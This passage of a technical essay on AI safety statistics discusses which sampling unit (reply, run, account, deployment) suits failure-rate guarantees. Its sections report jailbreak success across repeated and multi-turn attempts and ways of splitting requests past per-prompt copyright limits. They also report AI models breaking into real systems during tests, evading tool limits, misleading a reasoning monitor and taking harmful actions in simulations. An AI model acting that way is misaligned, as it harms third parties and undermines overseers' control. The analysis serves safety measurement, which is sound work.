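Their theorem states that if the calibration runs and the future run are exchangeable as complete runs, and if accepting more runs never lowers the loss, then the expected loss on the future run is at most α. Steps within a run can depend on each other in any way, because the proof uses only one number per run. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) proves a similar result for models that solve problems within a fixed token limit. The results are exchangeable if the tasks are exchangeable and each goes through the same fixed procedure with its own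 random seed.

### Failures that the final answer hides

Opoku and Banahene also show why checking only the final answer isn't enough. Let A be 1 if the system accepts the run, V be 1 if the final answer is visibly wrong, and U be 1 if something failed earlier, such as a wrong tool result. A run fails if either U or V is 1, so

P(accepted and failed) = P(accepted and V = 1) + P(accepted, V = 0 and U = 1).

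Suppose an agent handles 1,000 requests and the system accepts 800. Eight of the accepted answers are wrong, and another 60 look right but rely on a document that doesn't support them. As a share of all 1,000 requests, the failure rate is 0.8% if only final answers are checked and 6.8% if whole runs are checked. Whether the 60 matter depends on the definition of failure. Relying on a poor source may be harmless if the answer is correct, but deleting a database along the way does harm even if the final answer is correct.

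Opoku and Banahene's theorem holds for any calibrated score, including one based only on the final answer, as long as the audited loss counts failures anywhere in the run. They infer that the score must cover every part of the run, but the theorem doesn't require this. If the score predicts failures poorly, the system only has to stop more runs to reach the target.

The method was tested on agents whose retrieval and tools had been made less reliable than during calibration. The table gives the runs that the system accepted but that failed, as a share of all runs. The target was 8%.

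| Test | Calibrated on final answers | Calibrated on whole runs | ToolChain-CRC, which also adjusts for drift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated chain of tools | 10.4% | 1.3% | 0.6% |
| Retrieval from a public question set | 31.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Scripted question-answering agent | 12.2% | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| Running loop with retrieval and a counting tool | 35.5% | 22.9% | 5.5% |

Calibrating on whole runs made the biggest difference in the first three tests. It wasn't enough in the last one, where the result, 22.9%, was almost three times the target. The theorem doesn't cover that test because the shifted runs are not exchangeable with the calibration runs.

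The 5.5% is the share of all runs that were accepted and failed, including the runs ToolChain-CRC stopped in the total. It stopped 86.4% of runs in that test and accepted 13.6%, so about 40% of the accepted runs had failed (5.5/13.6). Because the guarantee limits accepted failures as a share of all runs, a system can meet it by accepting very few. The theorem doesn't limit the failure rate among accepted runs, which is what matters to someone who receives an accepted answer. The test was deliberately harsh, with retrieval failing in 91.4% of tasks.

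Opoku and Banahene's theorem for drifting conditions adds a term for how much the current runs differ from the calibration runs. On one shifted test, their median estimate of the combined margin for drift and sampling error was 0.675, more than eight times the target, so the theorem gave almost no guarantee. The observed rate was 0.3%, but the system had stopped 97.7% of the runs. None of the experiments used a commercial language model. The agents were simulations or scripted programs with deterministic tools, so the theorem still needs to be tested on the kinds of agents people deploy.

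### Budgets for separate stages

A developer can't tell from a bound on the whole run which part to fix. *Compositional Conformal Risk Control for Multi-Stage LLM Cascades* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the risk between the stages of a cascade, in which a cheap model answers first and passes the question to a more expensive one if its confidence is low. At most one stage accepts each question, so the total error rate is exactly the sum of the stages' contributions, where a stage's contribution is the share of all questions that it accepts and gets wrong. If a stage accepts 10 of 100 questions and gets two wrong, its error rate is 20% but its contribution is 2%. Each stage has its own risk budget and its own certification set, and it passes if (errors + 1)/(questions + 1) is within the budget. If any stage fails, the cascade isn't deployed.

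The experiments provide little evidence about strict targets. Sun and colleagues compare methods at a total budget of 45%, but on the MMLU benchmark the smallest model alone was wrong only 25.3% of the time. The reported gains over a single overall budget are 1.33 to 2 percentage points of accepted errors, or four to six questions in a test set of 300.

An agent run doesn't divide in this way, because several steps of the same run can fail. But a run can have only one first failure, so a tester could assign each failed run to the step where it first went wrong, and the shares would again add up. This would help with diagnosis but require many more runs. If a total failure budget of 1% is spread evenly over 200 steps, each step gets 0.005%, and passing takes 19,999 runs without a failure even if every run serves to check all 200 steps. With the whole run as the unit, the same formula gives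 99 runs. Li found a similar advantage for the larger unit in a two-stage system that detects network intrusions. With a large enough audit sample, directly auditing whole-pipeline failures gave a limit 13.7% tighter than splitting the budget, compared with 0.6% for a certificate built from the separate stages.

*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) uses an even smaller unit, a single field in a tool call, such as the recipient of an email. Its guarantee requires the fields to be exchangeable, but the fields in its data come from several runs and may have common causes. It reports violations of at most 0.06% against a 2% budget. The test used stored runs, in which the agents never continued after a blocked call, so it doesn't show what they would have tried next.

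### Searching the possible runs of one task

Sampling runs at random is an inefficient way to find rare failures. *Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2026) instead searches the tree of runs that a model could produce on one task. Its program, BOA, extends the model's text a few tokens at a time, executes the tool calls it reaches, and drops branches whose probability is too small compared with a typical run of the same length. The safety score is the total probability of the remaining safe runs divided by that of all remaining runs. The method resembles BEAVER's search over responses to one prompt, but it searches agent runs.

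The search found unsafe runs that ordinary tests missed. On tasks where all four tested models behaved safely when they always chose the most probable token, Llama 3.1 70B had an average score of 0.88. The average time per task was between 122 and 358 seconds, with a limit of ten minutes.

Unlike BEAVER's limits, BOA's score is not a bound. BOA ignores runs below its probability cut-off, but a thousand different unsafe runs, each with a probability of one in a million, have a combined probability of 1 in 1,000. BOA also estimates the outcome of unfinished branches from a few samples, without a confidence interval. In their experiments, Lin and colleagues report the share of explored runs that were safe. This share can be lower than the agent's real probability of behaving safely, because the search favours branches that look unsafe. Like BEAVER, BOA needs access to the model's token probabilities.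 The 72 test tasks are a balanced selection, so averaging even exact scores would not give the failure rate in use.

### When the deployed system differs from the calibrated one

Every guarantee from calibration runs assumes that future runs come from the same system doing the same kind of work. Li shows that when a calibrated classifier was moved to traffic from a different dataset, its prediction sets left out the correct label every time in all 12 tests, even where its top guess was right 78% of the time. Between 96% and 100% of the sets were empty, so an operator could have noticed the failure.

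Replacing the model has the same effect. *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026) explains that, for software-controlled machines, a threshold calibrated under one control policy holds only for that policy, and the next policy needs an extra margin for how much its behavior may differ. For a language-model agent, nobody knows how to compute a useful margin from the difference between two models, so the safe course is to recalibrate after each update.

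Changing the threshold can also change the runs. If the system waits until a run has finished and then accepts or rejects it, every threshold sorts the same finished runs, and the old records remain valid. But Opoku and Banahene also let the system search again or call a safer tool. If a stricter threshold triggers a second search at step 5, the records don't contain the rest of that run. A stricter threshold could also cause failures, for example if the second search finds a page with malicious instructions. This would violate the theorem's requirement that the loss rise steadily with λ.

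*Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) shows that some control is still possible when the loss is not monotone in the threshold. With m candidate thresholds and n calibration cases, the expected loss can exceed the target by an amount on the order of √(log(m)/n). For 100 thresholds and 1,000 runs, that expression is about 0.07, seven times a 1% target. *Performative Risk Control* (2025) covers thresholds that change the data they apply to, and its method chooses them cautiously enough to allow for the change. A simpler remedy is to fix the threshold, collect new runs with it switched on, and certify the system with that threshold like any other fixed system.

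Some researchers try to reuse the old runs by giving more weight to those that the new system is more likely than the old one to produce. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) does this for agents whose actions affect the data they collect. The weight of a run is a product of probability ratios, one for each action, so it can become very large over a long run. If a new model is twice as likely as the old one to take each of 20 actions in a recorded run, that run gets about a million times its original weight, and a handful of runs can then determine the result.

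### Runs whose length is unknown

ToolChain-CRC's accept rule applies only to a finished run, which is too late if the agent has already sent an email. If we check a score after every step instead, each check adds another chance of a false alarm. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) solves this problem for runs of unknown length.

A separate model, the verifier, scores the run after each action. E-valuator turns the scores so far into a ratio, their probability in a run that will fail divided by their probability in a run that will succeed. It learns this ratio from a few hundred labelled runs. It then records the highest ratio reached in each successful run of a separate calibration set. From these maximums, it sets the alarm level so that, with confidence 1 − δ, at most a share α of successful runs ever reach it. Taking the maximum reduces a run of any length to one number,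 so the whole run is again the sampling unit. With α = 1% and δ = 5%, the method needs at least 299 successful calibration runs, the same as the number of clean windows needed earlier.

E-valuator's guarantee limits false alarms on successful runs, not the number of failed runs that get through. On HotpotQA, a question-answering test, with the false-alarm limit α set to 40%, E-valuator stopped 78% of the failing runs and 31% of the successful ones. Using the verifier's raw scores instead stopped 84% of the failing runs and 60% of the successful ones. The token savings can be small. On a mathematics test, E-valuator kept 86% of the agent's original accuracy with 84% of its tokens, whereas skipping 16% of the problems at random would keep 84% of the accuracy.

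Sadhuka and colleagues point out that a user can swap the two roles and limit missed failures instead. A safety guarantee needs this version, but calibrating it requires failed runs. Limiting misses to 1% with 95% confidence takes at least 299 failed runs, and if 1 run in 1,000 fails, collecting them takes about 299,000 runs. A tester could provoke failures, but then the guarantee covers only failures like the provoked ones.

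E-valuator allows for runs of varying length, but not for runs that never end. Each calibration run has to finish so that someone can label it, and a future run much longer than the calibration runs has more chances to reach the alarm level. When an agent watches a company's inbox for months, its run has no natural end. A tester can count each day of its work as a run, but these runs aren't independent, because the agent carries its notes and unfinished tasks from one day into the next.

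### Memory between runs

Many agents save notes in one run and read them in later ones. Runs that share a memory are not exchangeable, because the first run starts with an empty memory and the hundredth starts with notes from the previous 99. Each run changes the procedure for the next, so the procedure is no longer fixed, as it is in *Decoupling Solving from Abstention*. *High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (2026) describes the closest case that the theory covers, a learning system whose behavior depends on its past observations. The data from such a system are dependent and generally not exchangeable, and weights that only compare the old behavior with the new don't fully account for this dependence.

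The earlier two-state example also works with runs in place of steps. The agent fails in 0.1% of runs with clean notes, saves a harmful note in 1% of them, and fails in 5% of runs from then on. A tester who starts every run with an empty memory measures a failure rate of 0.1%, however many runs the test includes. But when agents keep their notes between runs, 63% have a harmful note after 100 runs, and the next run fails 3.2% of the time, 32 times the measured rate. Testing one agent for 1,000 consecutive runs doesn't solve this, because those runs show only one history of notes.

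The developer could clear the memory before every run, both in testing and in use, which restores exchangeability but removes the memory feature. A tester could instead choose users at random, copy each one's memory, and run one new task from each copy. Those runs are independent draws, so Clopper–Pearson applies, but the bound holds only for memories as they were on the day of copying, and they keep growing. To cover that growth, the sampling unit must be larger and include every run that shares a memory, which for a personal assistant usually means everything in one user's account.

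## When should the unit be an account or the whole deployment?

Shared memory is one reason to count by account. Another is that after a refusal, a person can open a new conversation and ask again, even if the chatbot has no memory of earlier ones.

Suppose a service has a million accounts. A hundred belong to people who each try to get a dangerous answer in 1,000 separate conversations, and each try has a 1 in 1,000 chance of working. The other 999,900 accounts each hold ten ordinary conversations, none of which fail. If the hundred people keep trying even after they succeed, about 100 of the 10.1 million conversations fail, or 1 in 100,000. But about 63% of those people (1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) get a dangerous answer at least once. Both figures are right, and a developer who worries about misuse needs the second.

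A random sample of accounts wouldn't reveal it either, since only 1 account in 10,000 belongs to a determined person. The tester has to recruit or simulate such people and state how many attempts each one gets. Even then, accounts only approximate people, since one person may open several.

### Success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts

The 63% figure assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, whatever happened before. Persistence can be less useful than this implies, because some requests almost never work however often someone repeats them, or more useful, because people learn from refusals. The table shows four hypothetical models that all fail on 1% of first attempts.

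| Attempts | Every attempt has a 1% chance | The chance varies between requests | 1 request in 100 always works, the rest never | Each refusal adds 0.1 points to the next chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.0% | 1% | 14% |
| 100 | 63% | 22% | 1% | 99.8% |

In the second model, each request's chance of success follows a beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 9.9, so most requests almost never work and a few work often. In the fourth model, the attacker's chance of success rises from 1% on the first attempt to 10.9% on the hundredth.

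If a person repeats a request without learning anything, the independent-attempts formula gives an upper limit on the chance that at least one attempt succeeds. A request that works with probability q each time fails on all n attempts with probability (1 − q)ⁿ. This is a convex function of q, so its average over requests is at least (1 − p)ⁿ, where p is the average of q. The average chance of at least one success is therefore at most 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, and variation in q between requests can only lower it. This limit does not apply to a person who learns from earlier attempts.

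A published success rate for single attempts is consistent with all four columns. Measuring success after 1, 10 and 100 attempts distinguishes them, mainly because of the measurement at 100. The first two models differ by only 2.6 points after ten attempts, which would take many hundreds of test scenarios to detect, but by 41 points after a hundred. When success is measured this way, the sampling unit is a scenario with a stated number of attempts, so 3,000 attempts on 30 scenarios count as 30 draws.

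### Many turns or many tries?

An attacker can also make the extra attempts inside one conversation. In 2026 Cisco, which sells a product for securing AI systems, compared single-prompt and multi-turn attacks on 15 closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Amazon and xAI. Depending on the model, single-prompt attacks succeeded between 2.19% and 64.91% of the time, and multi-turn attacks between 7.89% and 88.30%. The models ranked differently on the two tests, and for eight of them the success rates differed by more than 15 percentage points.

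Cisco concludes that single-turn rates don't reliably indicate what an adaptive attacker can do. But *Multi-Turn Jailbreaks Are Simpler Than They Seem* (2025) argues that using many turns to jailbreak a model, or get it to break its rules, works much like making many attempts. *MT-JailBench* (2026) raises a related doubt about comparisons between attack methods. A multi-turn attacker must decide when to retry, change direction or stop, and one method may beat another simply because it has a larger search budget.

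We can test the "many tries" explanation on Cisco's figures by calculating how many independent single prompts would match the multi-turn success rate. If one prompt works with probability s and the multi-turn attack with probability m, that number is ln(1 − m)/ln(1 − s).

| Model | Single prompt | Multi-turn attack | Equivalent number of independent single prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 2.74% | 24.68% | 10.2 |
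| Gemini 3 Pro | 18.10% | 73.35% | 6.6 |
| Nova 2 Lite | 34.05% | 7.89% | 0.2 |

Anthropic's Claude models had single-prompt rates of 2.19% to 3.64% and multi-turn rates of 11.16% to 16.20%. If all requests were equally difficult, it would take between 3 and 8 repeated single prompts to match the multi-turn rates. The real number would be higher because requests differ in difficulty, but a patient person could still easily send that many. For these models, the gap may therefore come largely from extra chances.

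Amazon's Nova 2 Lite was an exception, with multi-turn attacks working less than a quarter as often as single prompts. Nova Lite, an earlier Amazon model, had an even larger drop of 34.74 points. More tries can't make an attacker less successful, so the drops probably occurred because Cisco used different collections of attacks for the single-turn and multi-turn tests. The two rates therefore have different reference distributions as well as different numbers of messages. A cleaner experiment would give the attacker the same goals and the same number of messages, whether sent in separate fresh chats or in a single conversation.

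It is also unclear whether Cisco's multi-turn rate counts attacks or conversations, but it seems to count attacks. The test contained 6,986 multi-turn attacks in 1,456 conversations, which is about 466 attacks and 97 conversations per model, or almost five attacks per conversation. No whole number of successes out of 90 to 105 conversations gives Gemini 3 Pro's rate of 73.35%, but 344 successes out of 469 attacks does. For GPT-5.4, treating 466 attacks as independent gives a 95% margin of error of about 4 points either way. If attacks in the same conversation succeed or fail together, the margin is closer to 9 points.

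A model's settings matter as much as the number of turns. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast failed on 88.30% of multi-turn attacks with written reasoning switched off and on 43.47% with it switched on. Where customers can choose the setting, two accounts that use the same model can face very different risks, so a guarantee has to state which configuration the tester ran.

### Privacy for one message or one person

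Privacy researchers met the same choice of unit in a setting with exact mathematics. Differential privacy, which Cynthia Dwork, Frank McSherry, Kobbi Nissim and Adam Smith introduced in 2006, limits how much one part of a dataset can affect what anybody learns from the whole. An algorithm M that releases results computed from data is ε-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring datasets D and D′ and any set S of possible results,

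P(M(D) is in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) is in S).

With ε = 0.1, replacing a dataset D′ with a neighbouring dataset D makes no result more than about 10.5% more likely. What this guarantees depends on the definition of "neighbouring". Neighbouring datasets differ in one record, such as one message, under event-level privacy, and in everything one person contributed under user-level privacy.

Event-level protection weakens quickly for people with many records. Removing one message changes the probabilities by a factor of at most e^ε, so removing all m of a person's messages changes them by a factor of at most e^(mε). If each message has ε = 0.1, a person who sends 26 messages a week, the ChatGPT average mentioned earlier, has a user-level ε of up to 2.6 for the week, which permits a factor of about 13. For a year's 1,352 messages, ε is up to 135, which is too large to give any meaningful guarantee.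 An event-level system can hide whether somebody wrote a particular message on Tuesday while revealing that the same person writes about an illness every day.

The privacy loss also adds up over queries. If an analyst asks k questions about the same data and each answer is ε-private, the answers together are kε-private, even if the analyst chooses each question after seeing the earlier answers. Each answer changes the probabilities by a factor of at most e^ε, whatever the earlier answers were, so k answers change them by a factor of at most e^(kε). The per-step guarantees that carry over to whole conversations also rely on a limit that holds after every possible history.

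For many small losses, simple addition is too pessimistic. Some answers happen to favour D and others D′, so the losses partly cancel. Dwork, Guy Rothblum and Salil Vadhan proved in 2010 that, if we allow an extra probability δ for the guarantee to fail, the total ε is at most

ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1).

With ε = 0.1, 100 queries and δ = one in a million, this gives 6.3 instead of 10. With ε = 0.01, 10,000 queries and the same δ, it gives 6.3 instead of 100.

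A data holder can set a total budget for each person and stop answering when the queries have used it up. A chat service could similarly suspend an account after 50 refused requests. If every attempt at a dangerous request has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, whatever the person tried before, the chance that the account ever succeeds is at most about 0.5%. That 1 in 10,000 bound is hard to establish for every history, including those that a skilled attacker would create. The limit also doesn't cover attempts the same person makes from a second account.

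### A copyright guarantee for one prompt

Copyright gives a case where a unit that looked natural turned out to be too small. In 2023 Nikhil Vyas, Sham Kakade and Boaz Barak proposed near access-freeness, a condition meant to stop a generative model from copying works in its training data. For each copyrighted work, they compare the model with a "safe" model that had no access to that work. In its strictest form, the condition requires that for every prompt x and every output y,

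P(model gives y to x) ≤ 2^k × P(safe model gives y to x).

A model without access to a novel has almost no chance of writing a page of it by accident. If the safe model produces a certain passage with probability 2⁻⁵⁰⁰ and k is 10, the real model produces it in one response with probability at most 2⁻⁴⁹⁰, which is effectively zero.

Near access-freeness limits the model on one prompt at a time, so Aloni Cohen argues in *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025) that it fails to prevent copying by someone who sends several. Suppose a user requests a passage in 50 short pieces, each of which the safe model would produce with probability 2⁻¹⁰. With k = 10, the condition allows the real model to produce each piece with probability 2¹⁰ × 2⁻¹⁰ = 1. The user can then get the whole passage word for word without any response breaking the rule. Over n prompts, the permitted factor grows from 2^k to 2^(nk),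 just as e^ε grows to e^(nε) for privacy.

Cohen's replacement makes the user the unit. It compares the real model with a "clean-room" model trained without the work in question. A user is β-blameless if they would copy that work with probability at most β when using the clean-room model. A training method is (κ, β)-clean if every β-blameless user copies with probability at most κ when using the real model. The definition treats a user as a whole way of behaving, including all their prompts, so splitting a request into pieces does not get around the guarantee. It does not protect people who set out to copy, since someone who types in half a novel and asks for small corrections would copy it with the clean-room model too. β can't be zero, because even random typing has some chance of reproducing a protected text.

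### Forecasting the worst of a hundred thousand queries

Some failures matter even if they happen to only one of a million accounts, and for those the unit has to be the deployment. Testers have to extrapolate from a smaller test to the whole deployment, and if that test has no failures, they have no failure rate to extrapolate from.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more information out of a clean test by estimating how close each query came to a failure. They call the probability that a query produces the unwanted behavior its elicitation probability. A query that the model refuses in every one of ten trials may still work once in 10,000. The method, developed mostly at Anthropic, then has three steps:

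1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p), which rises as p rises.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line to the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high.
3. Extend the line to the share of interest. In a deployment of 100,000 queries, this is the top 1 in 100,000.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies maximums. It implies that −log p, where p is the elicitation probability for the top 1/n of queries, shrinks as a power of n. Suppose that in the test, the top 1% of queries have an elicitation probability of at least 1 in a million, and the top 0.1% at least 1 in 10,000. In base 10, −log p is then 6 and 4, a ratio of two thirds, so the forecast multiplies −log p by two thirds for each further tenfold increase in n.

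| Top share of queries | Powers of ten | Elicitation probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 (measured) | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1 in 1,000 (measured) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 1 in 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 1 in 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.19 | 6.5% |

If we trust the curve, the average failure rate over all queries is about 1.3 in a million. A test that sampled one answer to each of 1,000 queries would have about a 0.1% chance of producing a failure. A service that handled a billion queries a day would have about 1,300 failures daily. About nine in ten of these would come from queries rarer than 1 in 1,000, most of which the test would not include.

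Jones and colleagues checked forecasts against larger samples of up to 100,000 queries requesting information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they forecast the worst of 90,000 queries from 900, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 86% of the time, compared with 72% over all their settings. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, compared with 2.4 for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the scores. Even if every forecast in the 72% had been off by a full factor of ten, the remaining 28% would have to be off by 3.5 powers of ten on average, or a factor of about 3,000. Most of the probabilities were tiny, so the absolute errors were small.

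The forecasts were too low, which is the dangerous kind of error, in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the simpler method. They did better on multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where the average error in the predicted worst case was 5 percentage points, compared with 12 for the simpler method. A smaller test sampled full answers and checked them for a telltale word. In that test, the forecasts were right 75% of the time about whether the worst query would elicit the behavior in more than half of attempts.

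Estimating an elicitation probability by brute force takes many samples. At a rate of 1 in 10,000, a tester who samples 500 answers has a 95% chance of seeing no failure. Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026), need fewer samples because they draw them from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, which fails often. They weight each failure by how much less likely the real model was to write that text than the unsafe version was. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with between a tenth and a twentieth of the samples, so 500 were enough for a rate of about 1 in 10,000. The method reduces the sampling needed for the first step of a forecast, but the tester still has to extrapolate to unseen queries.

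### When the forecast falls short

*Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* (2026) broke the error of this forecast into parts. Extrapolating from a limited number of top scores tends to predict too much risk, which is the safer mistake. But the forecast can be too low if the test set misses a rare kind of query on which the model often fails, because the line is then fitted without those queries. Suppose 1 query in 10,000 is of a kind on which the model fails half the time. A test of 1,000 queries has a 90% chance of containing none of them, while a deployment of 100,000 contains about ten and produces about five failures. A forecast fitted to the other queries would be far too low.

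This exception may be common in real traffic. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) tested the same forecast on toxic prompts that people had sent, taken from the WildChat collection. The forecast under-predicted the worst case for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Jones and colleagues had generated each set of queries by giving one model a single instruction, which probably produced a smoother range of queries than the public writes.

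Both papers propose training the model to make its failures easier to forecast, but so far this is a proof of concept. In an artificial game in which a model must keep a password secret, the training improved forecasts about 60-fold. Leaks fell from 388 in 8,064 sampled continuations to zero, but ordinary supervised training also eliminated them. On the real prompts, the first training runs ruined the models' replies, and the researchers had to change where in the response the training applied.

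Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and deployment queries come from the same distribution, and they don't study people who adapt their queries to the model. They also treat queries as independent draws and compute the chance of at least one failure by multiplying probabilities, as for the steps of an episode. Multiplying is correct for a fixed list of queries, because the model samples each answer separately. But the queries themselves aren't independent, because people copy prompts from each other. When somebody posts a prompt that causes failures, it stops being rare. In the worked example above, 100,000 independent queries would produce 0.13 failures on average. If 50,000 people copied the worst of those queries, which causes a failure 1.7% of the time, they would get more than 800 failures on average.

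### Copies that fail together

Copied prompts do so much damage because every conversation runs on the same model. Human advisers differ in training and temperament, so a trick that fools one may not fool another, but copies of a language model have identical weights and usually the same instructions, tools and surrounding software. Sampling makes their answers vary, but the probability of each answer in a given context is the same for every copy. A faulty update or misleading web page can therefore affect all of them at once.

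Shared causes bunch failures together without changing their average number. Take a service with a million conversations a day and an average of one failure a day. If failures are independent, 63% of days have at least one, and a day with more than five comes about once in five years. Now suppose failures happen only on the one day in 1,000 when something unusual reaches all copies, and that 1 conversation in 1,000 fails on that day. The average is still one failure a day, but 999 days in 1,000 have no failures and the other has about 1,000. A tester who samples on one day has a 99.9% chance of missing the problem, however many conversations the sample contains. By the rule of three, showing that such days are rarer than 1 in 1,000 would take 3,000 days without one, or more than eight years.

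The design effect gives the same result. If all the conversations in a deployment are one group and the correlation between them, ρ, is only 0.001, a million conversations carry as much information as 999 independent ones, and a billion carry as much as 1,000. With ρ near 1, they would carry little more information than a single conversation.

How much shared conditions matter depends on the claim. If the claim covers only this model version under this month's conditions, those conditions are fixed, so a million randomly drawn conversations count as a million independent samples. But most people who read a safety guarantee want to know about the future. For a claim about next month or the next version, the conditions are themselves a sample, and the tester has seen only one set of them.

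A September 2026 assessment by Anthropic contains some direct evidence of shared failure. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models that had been told they were in a simulation without internet access broke into real systems, because a faulty setup had left the internet connected. This happened in seven runs, which were grouped into four incidents. Four of the runs were separate attempts by Claude Opus 4.7 at the same test, and all four attacked the same real company. The same outside partner had built all the tests involved, so the seven runs arguably had one cause.

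Anthropic also built simulated versions of these situations and ran its models in them repeatedly. In one simulation, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs, and two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, did so in roughly 30%. Anthropic is cautious about how far simulated results apply to real situations. But if the real rate is close to 80%, once one copy has failed in such a situation, the next copy probably will too. Ten runs in one situation with ρ = 0.8 give about as much information as 1.2 independent runs, so a tester learns far more from ten different situations.

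A single good outcome is equally weak evidence. In one incident, an internal research model identified its target as real and stopped. When Anthropic restarted the model from points in the record of that incident, it continued the attack in most of the new runs.

The incidents also resemble the case in which forecasts fall short, because Anthropic's tests before release had never included a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was simulated or real. However large those tests were, they contained no queries of the dangerous kind from which to extrapolate.

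A monitor can fail for the same reason as the model it checks. Anthropic tested whether new monitors that read a model's written reasoning would have caught the incidents. They missed the one with Mythos 5 because the model's repeated statements that it was in a simulation misled the monitor too. Multiplying the model's failure rate by the monitor's miss rate would therefore understate the risk. But live monitors that can block an action caught these behaviors reliably.

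### Incidents without a denominator

Incident reports are the closest thing to data on whole deployments, but a count of incidents needs a denominator to become a rate. Anthropic's September assessment gives two. An initial scan covered about 141,000 records of runs in which Claude might have reached the internet during a cybersecurity test, and found three of the four incidents. The fourth was in a set of records that this scan had missed. A wider scan then covered about 481 million records, including other kinds of test, training runs and the logs of subagents (helper agents that a main agent starts), and found nothing else as severe.

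| Count | Records scanned | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| 6 runs | 141,000 | 1 in 23,500 |
| 3 incidents | 141,000 | 1 in 47,000 |
| 7 runs | 481 million | 1 in 69 million |
| 4 incidents | 481 million | 1 in 120 million |

The rates for nearly the same events differ by a factor of up to 5,000, depending on the denominator. The smaller denominator is more informative for this kind of failure, because a run with no route to the internet can't break into a real company. Even 141,000 is probably too large, since it includes runs that only might have had access. Dividing by the larger one shows how much of Anthropic's total activity contained such an event, but not all of its records are complete episodes, since one agent's work may produce several subagent logs.

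The counts also depend on how the search was done. The wider scan first looked for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and passed 9.2 million records to Claude for review. Claude could miss relevant cases in its review if it tends to mistake a real network for a simulated one, as Anthropic found in these incidents. The scan did find the four known incidents again, which is some reassurance.

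Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes four categories of milder behavior on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies: running commands on a server through a basic software flaw, submitting a sensitive form, getting around a restriction to reach data behind a token or a fee, and using link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool that fetches web pages. Anthropic considers these cases much less severe than the break-ins and their real-world impact minimal.

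The four are kinds of behavior, and each may cover a single run or thousands, so the count can't be compared with the four break-ins or with another company's list of incidents. To calculate a rate per agent episode, a reader would need the number of runs that showed each behavior and the number in which it could have occurred, such as runs that had live internet access and met a restriction. A longer list next year could mean that the models behave worse, that Anthropic ran more of them, or that it searched harder.

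## Which unit fits which claim?

Turning a count of incidents into a rate requires a denominator, and so does turning a count of failures in a pre-release test into a rate. Five criteria can guide the choice of sampling unit. No unit meets all five, so the criteria also show what a tester gives up with each choice.

### Five tests for a unit

A judge should be able to recognise the failure from one unit alone. If the harm lies in a sequence of replies, the failure rate per reply can be zero even when some conversations are harmful. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety assessment of the model, describes tests on self-harm and violence in which typically no single message reveals the user's harmful intent, although the whole conversation can. OpenAI also ran these tests with a safeguard that combines safety signals from several conversations, so even one conversation may sometimes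 be too small a unit.

The rule of three requires units to be close to independent. The turns of one conversation rarely are, and a tester who has seen no failures can't estimate the design effect needed to correct for their dependence. Conversations by the same person and agent runs that share a memory are also dependent, but less so. Accounts are closer to independent, although a faulty update still affects all of them at once.

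The unit should also match the decision the guarantee is meant to inform. An engineer deciding whether to hand a database migration to an agent wants to know the chance that this job goes wrong. A parent deciding whether a 14-year-old may have an account wants to know what might happen over a year of use. Neither can do much with a failure rate per reply. But the reply is the right unit for a manager whose team cleans up after bad replies, because the manager needs to know how many there will be per day.

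Nobody should be able to lower the failure rate easily just by changing where a unit starts and ends. Suppose the chance of a first failure is 0.05% at every turn, so 2.0% of 40-turn conversations fail. If the app starts a new chat every 20 turns, the rate per conversation falls to 1.0%, but a person who continues for 40 turns still has a 2.0% chance of encountering a failure. The developer may have made the change only to save computing costs. Users can also change the boundaries, since anyone can open a new chat and many people can open a second account.

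Finally, the tester has to be able to collect enough units. If a budget covers 300,000 replies and none fails, treating the replies as independent gives a 95% upper bound of 1 in 100,000 on the failure rate per reply. The same replies make up 30,000 ten-turn conversations, which give a bound of 1 in 10,000 per conversation. At ChatGPT's 2025 average of 26 messages a week, they make up about 2,700 account-months, which give a bound of about 1 in 900 per account-month. A month of use also takes a month to observe, unless the tester simulates users at a faster pace.

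| Unit | Failure visible inside it? | Close to independent? | Whose decision does it match? | Hard to redraw? | Enough to sample? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply | Often not | Not within a conversation | The team handling bad replies | Fairly | Yes |
| Conversation | Usually | Yes, apart from repeat users | A person with one question | No | Yes |
| Agent job | Usually | Yes, if jobs share no memory | Whoever assigns the job | Depends on who defines it | At a high cost |
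| Account over a month | Nearly always | Mostly | A parent, employer or regulator | Depends on the cost of a second account | Slowly |
| Whole deployment | Yes, if anyone can see it | Only one exists | The developer or a government | Yes | No |

Going down the table, failures become easier to recognise and dependence matters less, but samples become scarce. The conflict is less severe than it looks, because the tests concern different things. Visibility, the reader's decision and the edges determine what the claim should be about, while independence and sample size determine what evidence a tester can collect. A tester can therefore state the claim for a large unit, measure a small one, and convert:

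share of units that fail = (average replies per unit × failure rate per reply) ÷ (average bad replies in a failed unit).

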